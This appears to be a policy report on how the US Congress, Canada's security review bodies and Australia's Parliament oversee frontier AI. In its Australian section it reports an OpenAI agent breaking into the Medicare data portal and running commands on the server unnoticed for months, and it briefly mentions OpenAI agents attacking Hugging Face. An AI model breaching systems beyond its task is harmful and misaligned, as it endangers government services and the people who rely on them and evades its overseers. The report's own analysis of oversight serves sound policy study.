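Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that the committee would work on legislation and hear from a range of experts. Van Hollen also wanted to move existing bills through the Senate and strengthen oversight by the current committees without waiting for the joint committee.

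*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, makes a similar proposal, citing the danger from automated AI research and development. If AI systems take over improving AI, their abilities could advance faster than legislators can respond. The think tank considers this threat serious and urgent enough for decisive action by Congress.

The evidence for concern about automated research is stronger than the evidence for any forecast of its results. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank IFP, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI or what risks it would create. It still recommended some preparation. METR found that AI was probably accelerating Anthropic's research, but it relied on access that the company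 had granted. A joint committee tracking the subject from year to year would need a way to get company records even when the company objected.

Working jointly would let both chambers hear the same evidence at the same time. Companies would not have to answer the same questions twice, but Congress would have fewer chances to catch a misleading answer.

### The commission

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a commission that would include leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and private companies, including AI developers. It would first report after six months. Baird does not specify the commission's staff, its access to classified material, or whether it could compel evidence.

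It would answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it lack?
- What duties should developers and users of AI have, and who should enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird wants Congress to require two safeguards immediately, without waiting for the answers: government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside companies.

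| | Senate select committee (Hickenlooper) | Joint select committee (Center for American Progress) | Commission (Baird) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Senators | Senators and representatives | Legislators, former officials, experts, companies and public interest groups |
| Power to compel evidence | Unspecified "power" | Depends on the measure creating it | None specified |
| Lifetime | Not specified | Usually temporary for this type of committee | First report after six months, with no end date |
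| Staff | Unspecified "resources" | Depends on its budget | Not specified |
| Secret material | Not specified | Depends on its mandate, and staff would need clearance | Not specified, and outsiders would need clearance |
| Writing law | Not specified | Only if both chambers allow it | Recommendations only |

Select committees differ in their permanence and powers. The Senate's select committee on intelligence is permanent, writes bills, handles classified material and reserves seats for members of other committees with an interest in its work. The House select committee on China, created in 2023, can investigate and recommend but cannot write bills. A Senate select committee on AI could follow either model.

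The three proposals also face different obstacles. The Senate can create a select committee by itself, but a joint committee needs both chambers to agree. A commission with legal powers would normally need a law, which the president could veto. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’* (Rosenberg, 2026). Ending debate on a contested measure usually takes 60 votes, so opponents could force them to find four more.

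### The atomic energy committee

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, a year after the United States used atomic bombs against Japan. Its nine senators and nine representatives could send bills to both chambers, a power that most joint committees lack. The law also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This gave members access to secret information, and they also had specialist staff.

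The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the best American precedent for a strong AI committee, but also a warning. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics accused the joint committee of championing the industry it was supposed to oversee. Members who had spent years building up the nuclear programme had little incentive to publicise its weaknesses. Congress separated the agency's two roles in 1974. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its responsibilities among other committees, much as responsibility for AI is divided today.

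The duty to keep Congress informed would also be less useful for AI. In 1946 the government controlled the nuclear programme, so one agency held most of the important information, whereas private companies hold it for frontier AI. If Congress applied the 1946 wording to CAISI, a joint committee would learn what CAISI knew, which might be only what companies had agreed to share. A modern version would need to place the duty on developers as well.

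### The 9/11 Commission

The 9/11 Commission could not write law, but it influenced legislation considerably. Congress created the commission in November 2002 with five Republican and five Democratic members, subpoena power and about 80 staff. The commission reported in July 2004, and by the end of that year Congress had passed a major intelligence law that drew on its work.

Baird cites the commission as a model for building agreement quickly, but it took 20 months and built on earlier work. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a private task force on security and information, which produced a plan within six months for agencies to share more intelligence. The commission later took up many of the task force's ideas. An AI commission could likewise save time by starting from existing research, such as METR's investigation of the July incident.

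The commission also had an attack to explain, and the victims' families pressed Congress to act. Members of an AI commission would have to agree about disasters that have not happened. Baird's other precedent, a congressional commission set up after the Cold War, suggests how difficult that can be. It advised the intelligence agencies to pay more attention to threats such as international terrorism years before the attacks of September 2001, but the government was still unprepared.

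### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2018 to 2021, is the commission closest in subject to Baird's proposal. Congress created it in an annual defence policy law, and congressional leaders and agency heads appointed its members. According to CNAS's *Congress Can Help the United States Lead in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), its task was to recommend ways to advance AI to strengthen national security. This task made it well suited to questions about competition and military use, but less suited to deciding whether companies should slow down.

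Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired its 15 members, who included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the technology well, but some of their companies stood to gain if the government bought more of it. Baird's plan to include AI developers would create a more direct conflict of interest, because her commission would recommend rules for those developers.

Congress enacted some of the commission's recommendations before the commission had finished its work. However, counting them could overstate the commission's influence, because Congress sometimes adopted only the first step. For example, the commission wanted a national research resource to give scientists computing power and data for AI, but the defence law for fiscal 2021 only set up a task force to plan one.

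The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 law, shows why it helps to appoint serving legislators. Four sat on it, including members of the armed services committees. Federal News Network reported that the commission's leading recommendations had "taken hold" in the annual defence bill. These members could argue for their proposals while Congress was writing the bill, which outside experts cannot do.

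Baird's commission would have the same advantage, but if Congress created it in January 2027, its first report would not arrive until July. By then the armed services committees will probably have drafted the next defence bill, though members could still propose amendments.

### Delay and loss of expertise

AI is advancing so quickly that any delay matters, and a commission's final report could be out of date before Congress had debated it. British testers found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow about 2.3-fold during Baird's six months and 16-fold during the 20 months that the 9/11 Commission took.

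Legislators also already have dozens of AI bills to consider across the two chambers, as Bullis (2026) describes in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed leaders in September for a vote on theirs, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A new committee could give leaders an excuse to postpone such votes.

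Van Hollen and Baird both try to avoid this by asking for some measures immediately. Congress could also give the new body a deadline for its first recommendations and let it keep investigating afterwards. An early law on incident reporting, for example, could help it gather evidence for later laws.

A new committee might also weaken Congress's existing expertise. The existing committees know the laws and agencies in their own fields, while members of an AI committee would have to learn about all of them. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that one senior Democrat on a House committee supported a select committee because it could "do that work for me". Delegating the work would save staff time, but it could leave the health or banking committee unable to judge an AI proposal in its own field.

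Technical staff who served all of Congress would help it oversee AI whether or not legislators created a committee. The Office of Technology Assessment did this kind of work until Republicans closed it in 1995. Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and Van Hollen also wants to bring it back. Its experts could advise several committees, such as Commerce and Armed Services. But they could not order a company to hand over records, so they would not replace a committee with subpoena power.

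### Turf, capture and concentrated power

Existing committee chairs have the most to lose from a new committee that can write law. Solender reports that some House members have already objected in private that a select committee could clash with their own committees over jurisdiction. Gallego and Hickenlooper reduce this conflict by proposing a committee that would make recommendations or complement existing committees. However, its bills would have to pass through the same divided system that prompted the proposal.

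Congress could instead let the new committee write bills and give the existing committees a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to review the parts that affect them. The new committee could also reserve seats for members of those committees, as the Senate's intelligence committee does. The Commerce and Judiciary committees would still have input but could not hold up a bill indefinitely.

A single committee would make lobbying simpler for AI companies, which would need to win over perhaps twenty legislators. Its members and staff would also depend on those companies for much of their information, and some would hope to work for them later. The history of the atomic energy committee suggests that expertise alone does not protect a committee from industry influence. Congress could limit how long members serve, restrict staff from joining the companies they oversee, and require the committee to hear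 from critics. It could also leave promoting the AI industry to other committees.

Industry can also influence the existing system. To block a bill, a company may need to persuade only one of the committees that share responsibility for it.

Sharing control equally between the parties would prevent either from using the committee against the other, but it could produce deadlock. In 2011 Congress set up a joint committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to reduce the budget deficit, and guaranteed a vote without amendments on any bill it proposed, but the members could not agree on one. An AI committee could lower this risk by requiring a majority to approve legislation but letting either party's leader call hearings and demand documents. The committee could then investigate an incident even if its members disagreed about regulation.

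### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would create an executive department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, to oversee AI. The bill would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public. A new scientific board would advise the department.

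The department could therefore stop a dangerous release, which no congressional committee could do by itself. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Officials would have to decide how much deception or self-modification would trigger the ban, and their decisions would affect systems that companies already use.

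The immediate difficulty is winning political support. Creating a department requires a law, and in September President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which favours safeguards, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the risk but wanted a more measured approach.

An AI department would also need oversight. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security, then less than two years old, answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. If Congress created an AI department without reorganising its committees, the department's officials could face the same problem. The department and a select committee would therefore do different jobs, and Congress could create both.

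### Support at the start of December

Gallego, Luján, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen are all Democrats. So is Representative Ted Lieu, who privately proposed a select committee to House leaders before the November election. In September, Solender's sources mostly described the idea as widely supported, with a decent chance of success. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it.

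The election strengthened both men's positions. House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker on 18 November (PBS News, *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first*, 2026) and chose Lieu for a leadership role (Williams, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*, 2026). A House select committee needs only a majority vote in the House, so Jeffries could probably get one approved without Republican support if Democrats stayed united.

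That unity isn't certain. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted much broader regulation. A select committee would bring the two groups together, but its members would still have to choose between the two approaches.

Popli (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Van Hollen made AI regulation a key part of his Senate leadership campaign. On 1 December he lost to Schumer, reportedly by 38 votes to 12. The vote was for a leader, so it does not show how many senators oppose a joint committee. But it leaves the decision with Schumer, who has emphasised the existing committees. His spokesperson told Giella in November that Schumer had been working with the incoming chairs on "comprehensive legislation", but did not commit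 him to a new committee.

Republican support is harder to find. Gallego had written to John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, as well as to Schumer. In September, House Republican leaders gave no sign of treating AI as urgent, although one House Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session on it. Hawley's work with Blumenthal shows that some Republicans will support AI legislation, but they might not support a new committee.

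In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules for AI quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The House will have an early chance to create a select committee in January 2027, when the new Congress adopts its rules.

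## Canada: cleared parliamentarians and an expert review agency

Canada divides the review of its secret security work between two permanent bodies. A committee of legislators with security clearances examines whether the government has the right laws, policies and organisation, while an agency of appointed experts examines whether departments act lawfully. In October 2025, the agency began a review of how security bodies use and govern AI. By early December 2026, the agency had published no findings and the committee had not announced a review of AI. The committee and the agency can both see secret files, but neither has power over the companies that build frontier AI.

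### Who sits on them and what they can see

Parliament created the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) in June 2017 by passing the *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (Justice Canada, 2017). The prime minister appoints its members. NSICOP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists eight members of the House of Commons and three senators. Legally, however, NSICOP is not a committee of Parliament, and it sends its reports to the prime minister first.

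The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) began work in July 2019. Under Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019), it has a chair and three to six other members. The prime minister recommends them after consulting the party leaders in both houses, and they serve terms of up to five years, renewable once. The agency's staff includes specialists in law and technology.

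| | NSICOP | NSIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Laws, policy, organisation and spending | Whether departments' actions are lawful, reasonable and necessary |
| Access | Secret material across the federal government | Anything a department holds, including legal advice |
| Exceptions | Cabinet papers, the identities of confidential sources and some police investigations; ministers can refuse some operational details | Cabinet papers |
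| Power to stop a review | A minister, if a review of a department's activities would harm national security | Nobody, under the act |
| Reports to | The prime minister, who presents a version to Parliament | The ministers concerned, with a yearly report to the prime minister that also goes to Parliament |
| Who can remove text | The prime minister, on security and similar grounds | NSIRA, which must consult department heads about secret and legally privileged material |

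NSIRA also decides for itself whether information is relevant to a review. Departments may disagree about what counts as AI, but an official could not withhold the records of a pattern-recognition program by arguing that the program was ordinary software.

Neither body has a right to see cabinet confidences, the papers that record or inform ministers' private discussions. Reviewers could therefore read an intelligence assessment warning about loss of control over AI, but not the cabinet papers on how to respond. They might establish what officials knew without learning why ministers decided not to act.

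### Policy and legality

NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes its role and NSICOP's as complementary. NSICOP examines the security agencies' effectiveness, their legal framework and broad trends. NSIRA looks closely at particular operations and checks whether they complied with the law. The law requires the two bodies to avoid unnecessary duplication, and NSIRA may share information with NSICOP.

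If the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) used an AI system to choose people to investigate, NSIRA could check whether CSIS had collected the data lawfully and whether officers had verified the system's suggestions. NSICOP could ask whether the law was out of date and who coordinated the use of such systems across government. Planning for a loss of control fits NSICOP's role better, because a department can be unprepared for one without breaking any law. But NSIRA may make any finding it considers appropriate in a review, so the division of work between the two bodies is partly a matter of choice.

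NSIRA reviewed how the military collects information online. It found that the military had legal authority for the work but did not systematically record which approved operation each search supported, according to The Canadian Press' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military’s online intelligence activities* (2026). The military had also failed to evaluate 15 data suppliers that specialise in information about individuals. The defence department replied that it was studying the findings and considering ways to strengthen oversight where appropriate. Reviewers could look for the same weaknesses in the use of AI by checking whether staff record what they use a model for and whether anyone has assessed the company supplying it.

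Legislators have an advantage when the remedy is a new law. In March 2025, NSICOP sent the prime minister a classified report on how hard it is for investigators to read digital communications, even with a court's permission. It recommended a law requiring communications companies to be able to intercept messages. In June the government introduced a bill that would impose such a duty on some companies, and it later cited the bill in its formal response to the committee. Police and intelligence agencies wanted similar powers, so NSICOP was probably not the only influence.

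Elections interrupt NSICOP's work. When Parliament dissolved in March 2025, every appointment to the committee ended, and seven of the eleven members of the next committee were new. NSIRA works year-round, whatever happens in Parliament, which suits a technical subject that takes time to learn. But its members cannot introduce a bill or vote on a budget.

### The review of AI

NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, announced the AI review on 27 October 2025 in a letter to the prime minister and twelve other ministers. She copied it to 22 senior officials, including the heads of CSIS, the federal police (RCMP) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which gathers electronic intelligence and defends government networks. She also copied officials from bodies less obviously involved in security, such as the food inspection agency, the nuclear safety commission and the public health agency.

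The letter, published as NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out a review of how departments define, use and govern AI in their security and intelligence work. NSIRA wants a baseline to guide later reviews and will look for gaps and risks that need further attention. Definitions matter because if one agency counts only chatbots as AI and another includes older facial recognition software, a government-wide rule on AI would cover different tools in each.

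Reviewers can ask for documents, written explanations, briefings, interviews, surveys and access to computer systems. They may also inspect some systems independently. Inspection would be especially useful for testing human control, because an agency's policy might require an officer to approve each action by an AI agent while the system's records show that officers approve hundreds an hour without reading them.

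NSIRA has been building the skills for this kind of work. After a pilot in 2025, it set up a permanent programme of short reviews based on independent technical analysis, according to its *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific CSE Activity* (2026). The law also allows it to hire outside specialists.

The public knows only the outline of what NSIRA will examine. Canadian security agencies have used AI to translate documents and detect malicious software, according to a January 2026 report carried by the radio station CJME. CSIS was running pilot projects across the organisation, and CSE had promised to test rigorously and keep trained people involved. In 2024 a federal advisory group urged the agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they used and planned to use. CSIS and CSE agreed that openness was important but said their security work limited what they could disclose.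 NSIRA's reviewers can check the agencies' assurances against secret records that the public cannot see.

NSIRA lists the review as in progress, and the letter sets no completion date. Earlier reviews suggest that the public may wait a long time for the findings. The military review's reference number, 24-10, indicates that it belonged to NSIRA's 2024 programme, and its findings became public in November 2026. If the AI review takes as long, its findings will appear in late 2027. In another case, the public learned in September 2026 that CSIS may have broken the law in operations in 2022 and 2023 (Bronskill, 2026, *Watchdog finds problems with spy service's use of legal authority*). A delay of that length would be worse for AI, because an agency could have replaced the system before the public learned of its faults.

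Deschamps sent her letter nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It does not mention loss of control, but her terms are broad enough to include it. NSIRA could ask which Canadian security bodies run AI agents, what those agents can reach and whether staff have practised stopping them.

### What the legislators have examined

NSICOP has recently examined the role of the prime minister's national security adviser, the financing of terrorism and, since June 2026, the collection of foreign intelligence. Its clearest public reference to AI is in the report on intercepting communications, where it asked for a strategy that considered problems from "emerging technology, e.g., artificial intelligence". The government agreed and said the public safety minister would explore how best to address emerging technology, but it gave no deadline.

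Two of these reviews could still deal with AI. The review of the security adviser's role is relevant because someone would have to coordinate departments in an AI emergency, and the foreign intelligence review is relevant because most frontier developers are abroad. Outside Canada, CSIS may gather intelligence on foreign states and organisations only if it concerns a security threat, and Canada has relied on allies for some other foreign intelligence. Members could ask whether the government would learn of a dangerous AI project overseas without waiting for an ally to share the information.

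Outsiders cannot tell whether members are asking this question. The Canadian Press' *Intelligence committee scrutinize Canada's ability to spy overseas* (2026) reports that the committee's staff would not discuss the review's scope or timing, or make the chair available for an interview. The government is also preparing its first national security strategy in more than twenty years, which will give NSICOP new commitments to check.

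### Where their access stops

NSIRA has a right to any information a department holds, including secret assessments of AI threats and records that companies have given the government. It can also examine the government's side of a commercial relationship. For example, it opened a review of whether CSE's work with companies complied with the law, according to NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Industry Partnerships*.

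NSIRA cannot order a developer to hand over a model, explain a test or report an incident. Schwab and colleagues found that Canada has no provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, so departments may know little about failures inside companies. If NSIRA found no sign of a dangerous model in their files, that could mean either that no such model existed or that nobody had told the government about it.

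When a foreign investor makes binding promises to remove a threat to Canada's national security, the industry minister must tell NSICOP within 30 days who made them. The committee received four such notices in 2025. If a foreign company bought a Canadian AI developer on these terms, members would learn of the deal, but not how the developer's models behaved.

### Criticisms and the government's answers

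NSICOP reported that in 2025 no minister blocked a review or refused it information on national security grounds. That is encouraging, but it does not cover late or incomplete answers, or material that the law bars the committee from seeing. Members want better access to information and more freedom to exchange it with other review bodies.

NSIRA has a stronger legal right to information but still struggles to use it. In its 2024 report, it welcomed faster and fuller answers from several departments, but described inconsistent disclosure as "routine" and complained that some institutions resisted its right of access. It takes such disputes to senior officials and then to ministers, "with mixed results". When asked about the AI review, the RCMP said it embraced independent examination, but it remains to be seen whether it will give reviewers the systems and records they request.

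NSIRA also cancelled a review of CSIS because a gap in the law left NSIRA staff without legal protection, according to Unpublished's *Intel watchdog cancelled CSIS review because of lack of legal protection* (2025). NSIRA's leaders said this had happened only once, but warned that it could affect future reviews of subjects likely to lead to civil lawsuits. AI could easily become one of those subjects, for example if a system wrongly identified people as threats and they sued.

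The prime minister's control over NSICOP's reports is harder to defend than the need to keep intelligence sources out of them. The prime minister is answerable to Parliament for what is withheld, but also leads the government that the committee is judging. Britain's cleared committee has the same problem. NSIRA's act avoids it by making the agency responsible for its own public reports, and NSIRA says no minister or senior official has editorial control over them. Departments can still press for cuts. NSIRA complained of "overbroad, unsubstantiated or excessive" requests for cuts in every case where someone sought its documents under the access to information law.

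One of NSIRA's 2024 reviews, on a CSE policy framework, produced ten findings and seven recommendations that remained too classified to summarise in its annual report. The same could happen to the AI review. NSIRA can send Parliament a special report when it considers publication to be in the public interest, and first did so with a review of intelligence on Chinese political interference.

NSICOP's reports can also take months to reach other legislators. The committee delivered two reports to the prime minister on 4 March 2025, and Parliament received them on 15 September. An election and a change of committee explain part of the delay.

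The government can also be slow to respond to NSICOP's recommendations. It gave no formal response in 2024 to a recommendation for a framework on hostage-taking by terrorists, then reported a year later that officials had developed one. Parliament was supposed to begin a review of NSICOP's founding act in 2022. NSICOP described that review as three years overdue and asked the government to refer it to a parliamentary committee.

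The government disagrees with NSICOP on some points, including the need for new policies on buying and using software that secretly extracts data from a suspect's device. It answered that courts already authorise the software's use, that CSIS has had an internal committee reviewing new technology since 2020, and that the RCMP has had a similar programme since 2021. It agreed, however, to look for gaps between the two organisations' policies. Those internal checks should also apply to new AI tools for investigations, so NSIRA could test the government's answer by following one such tool through the approval process.

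### AI in Parliament's ordinary committees

Much of the public discussion of frontier AI has taken place in committees without special access to classified information. The House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026) records that the House ethics committee has been studying AI and its regulation under a motion of September 2025. One witness, identified in the House transcript as Mr. Leahy, urged Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil because such a system could overpower even the national security apparatus. The Senate has asked its social affairs committee to report on AI's risks and benefits by 31 December 2026.

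Members of several parties are now interested in a permanent House committee on AI, according to *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026). Such a committee could question developers in public, which would help with matters that NSIRA and NSICOP cannot reach. It would not normally see the government's classified assessments, so its members would have to judge the companies' answers without them.

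## Australia: a joint select committee on AI

Australia's Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026 and received its final report by late November. In between, the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, and that the government had not known until September. The committee questioned OpenAI within weeks and proposed placing independent experts inside AI companies. But it had little time, a very broad subject and no special access to secret material. By early December the government had announced plans for an AI safety regulator, but did not appear to have responded to the committee's report.

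### How Parliament set it up

The idea for the committee came from the opposition. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for the committee on 20 August, and both Houses passed the necessary resolutions that day. Its members came from both Houses and both sides of politics. The deputy chair was Jonathon Duniam, a Liberal senator who speaks for the opposition on home affairs.

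The Houses normally give a joint committee power to call witnesses and demand documents. But a summons would be hard to enforce against an executive in California, so the committee depended partly on companies' willingness to attend, as its British counterparts did.

National security was one of 13 areas the committee had to examine, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, an early guide for businesses from the law firm Clayton Utz (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The others included data sovereignty (control over where the country's data is held and who can access it), the adequacy of existing laws, productivity, living standards and copyright.

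Submissions closed on 14 September, 25 days after the committee began, and the final report was due by 30 November. The public first heard about the break-in ten days after submissions closed, so the written evidence could hardly have covered the case that later dominated the inquiry.

### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, offers Medicare statistics through an online portal. In June an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was working on a task about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

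Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave Parliament in November. Times in the table are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
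| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the break-in happened on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Time zones probably explain the difference, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

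According to OpenAI's email, the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Albanese, who disclosed the incident in a speech to the United Nations, also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. However, Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems might have been affected.

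The known harm would score at most 1 for impact on the British register's scale. The case is more useful as a test of how quickly a warning is passed on.

The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the break-in, which it found only by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The next 29 days of delay are harder to excuse. A company might reasonably take time to confirm what its agent had done and look for other victims, but it could have sent a short warning first. The weakness was still there when Services Australia's staff checked in September, so a criminal could have used it at any time in the nearly three months after the break-in.

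The government was also slow to act. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff didn't begin checking the claim until after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived. By then, some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

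### The missing duty to notify

Australia has laws on reporting breaches, but they mostly apply to the organisation that suffers one. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report the loss of personal information it holds if serious harm is likely. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber attacks on their own systems. Neither rule helps much when the company responsible for an attack knows about it but the victim does not.

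OpenAI therefore appears to have had no specific legal duty to tell the Australian government what its agent had done. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee in early October that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

A rule requiring developers to report within 24 hours of discovery would have produced a warning by 13 August, four weeks earlier than the real one, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days. To do that, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in when it happens. Kwon said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model reaches the internet in a way it should not, but the company did so voluntarily.

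The government would also need a suitable place to receive reports. Staff at a single 24-hour contact point could have told Services Australia, the cyber security coordinator and the prime minister's office on the same day.

Parliament needs its own notification requirement, because a company's report to an agency does not automatically reach legislators. The United States requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its rules on autonomous weapons. Australia could similarly require a minister to tell a parliamentary committee about a serious AI incident within a fixed time, in confidence if necessary.

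### What the committee recommended

The committee did not wait for its final report. On 12 October, less than three weeks after the breach became public, it wrote to Albanese with early advice. According to Xinhua, it wanted the government to:

- place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents
- require companies to give security agencies early access to new models if they wanted to train them in Australia
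- review the protection of government data immediately
- establish a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and review new rules quickly when needed.

Independent experts might have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, because they could have reported the incident themselves. They would have been less help in June and July, when the company's own staff had not yet noticed the incident. Australia would also need the agreement of American companies, or of the American government, to place experts in the companies' offices. Baird's proposal for independent reviewers inside companies is for the United States, where Congress could require them.

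The condition on training gives Australia some bargaining power, since companies want sites with land and energy for data centres. But it would not bind a company that trained its models elsewhere, and that company's agents could reach an Australian website just as easily.

The final report, which the committee had delivered by 24 November, contains more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes support for an AI safety regulator and for a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Other recommendations cover payment for creators whose work trains AI models, consultation with workers before employers introduce AI, and help for small businesses.

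The committee also wants more frontier AI development in Australia. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported investment in data centres, computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and the ability to train frontier models in the country, with conditions on the companies that train them. A sensible argument for this is that Australia could regulate a developer on its own soil more easily than one abroad. But the next committee would then be promoting an industry while checking its safety, a combination that damaged the reputation of the American joint committee on atomic energy.

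An earlier inquiry had been more specific about regulating AI by risk. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), a Senate select committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The law would define high risk by general principles, with a list of examples that explicitly includes general-purpose models. According to Webb and colleagues, by August 2026 the government had ruled out a single economy-wide framework but was planning compulsory standards.

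Parliament's public accounts and audit committee gave the most detailed advice on the government's own use of AI. Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use* records the committee's concern that the technology would soon outpace the government's ability to govern it. The Robodebt scheme, in which the government used an automated calculation to pursue welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe, gives Australia good reason to take this seriously. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the scheme as a case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. The Medicare breach exposed a different weakness, in how well the government protects its systems from other people's AI.

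### The government's response

The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review of cyber risks from AI. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One proposal was that officials consider deadlines for reporting AI misbehaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The review did not create a reporting duty or set a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*. The government also proposed an AI safety regulator that day, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

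How much of this came from the committee is unclear. The regulator was already government policy two weeks before the final report endorsed it, and ministers were already planning AI legislation for early 2027 before the breach became public. The committee's October letter may have added pressure for incident reporting, but so did the breach and OpenAI's statement that it would accept such a rule.

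The final report's recommendations are now with the government. The last comparable report came from a Senate committee that finished its work in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026. A similar delay would put the reply to the new report in March 2028, about a year after the planned legislation is due in Parliament.

### The intelligence committee's share

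Australia's cleared committee, the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, reviews the administration and spending of six intelligence agencies. It can take classified evidence, but the law bars it from reviewing particular operations. The Parliament of Australia lists the committee's review for 2022–23 among four earlier parliamentary inquiries relevant to AI, so its members have dealt with the subject before.

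The Medicare breach is an example of an incident that neither committee could fully examine. The Australian Signals Directorate, which leads the government's technical defence against cyber attacks, is one of the six agencies, but Services Australia is not. The intelligence committee could therefore ask whether the directorate had the staff and money to detect AI agents. The AI committee could question Services Australia and OpenAI in public, but had no comparable right to the directorate's classified assessments. If the directorate had warned ministers about AI agents before June, the members examining the breach might never have found out.

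A permanent AI committee could reduce this problem by reserving seats for members of the intelligence committee. Those members could not repeat secrets to their colleagues, but they would know which questions to pursue in the classified setting.

A public list of national risks would also help, because both committees could start from the same risk scores. Australia does not appear to publish an equivalent of Britain's National Risk Register, so legislators cannot look up whether the government treats AI as an acute risk, a chronic one or neither. The government published a national climate risk assessment in 2025, which suggests it could do the same for another long-term danger.

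### Whether a dedicated committee worked

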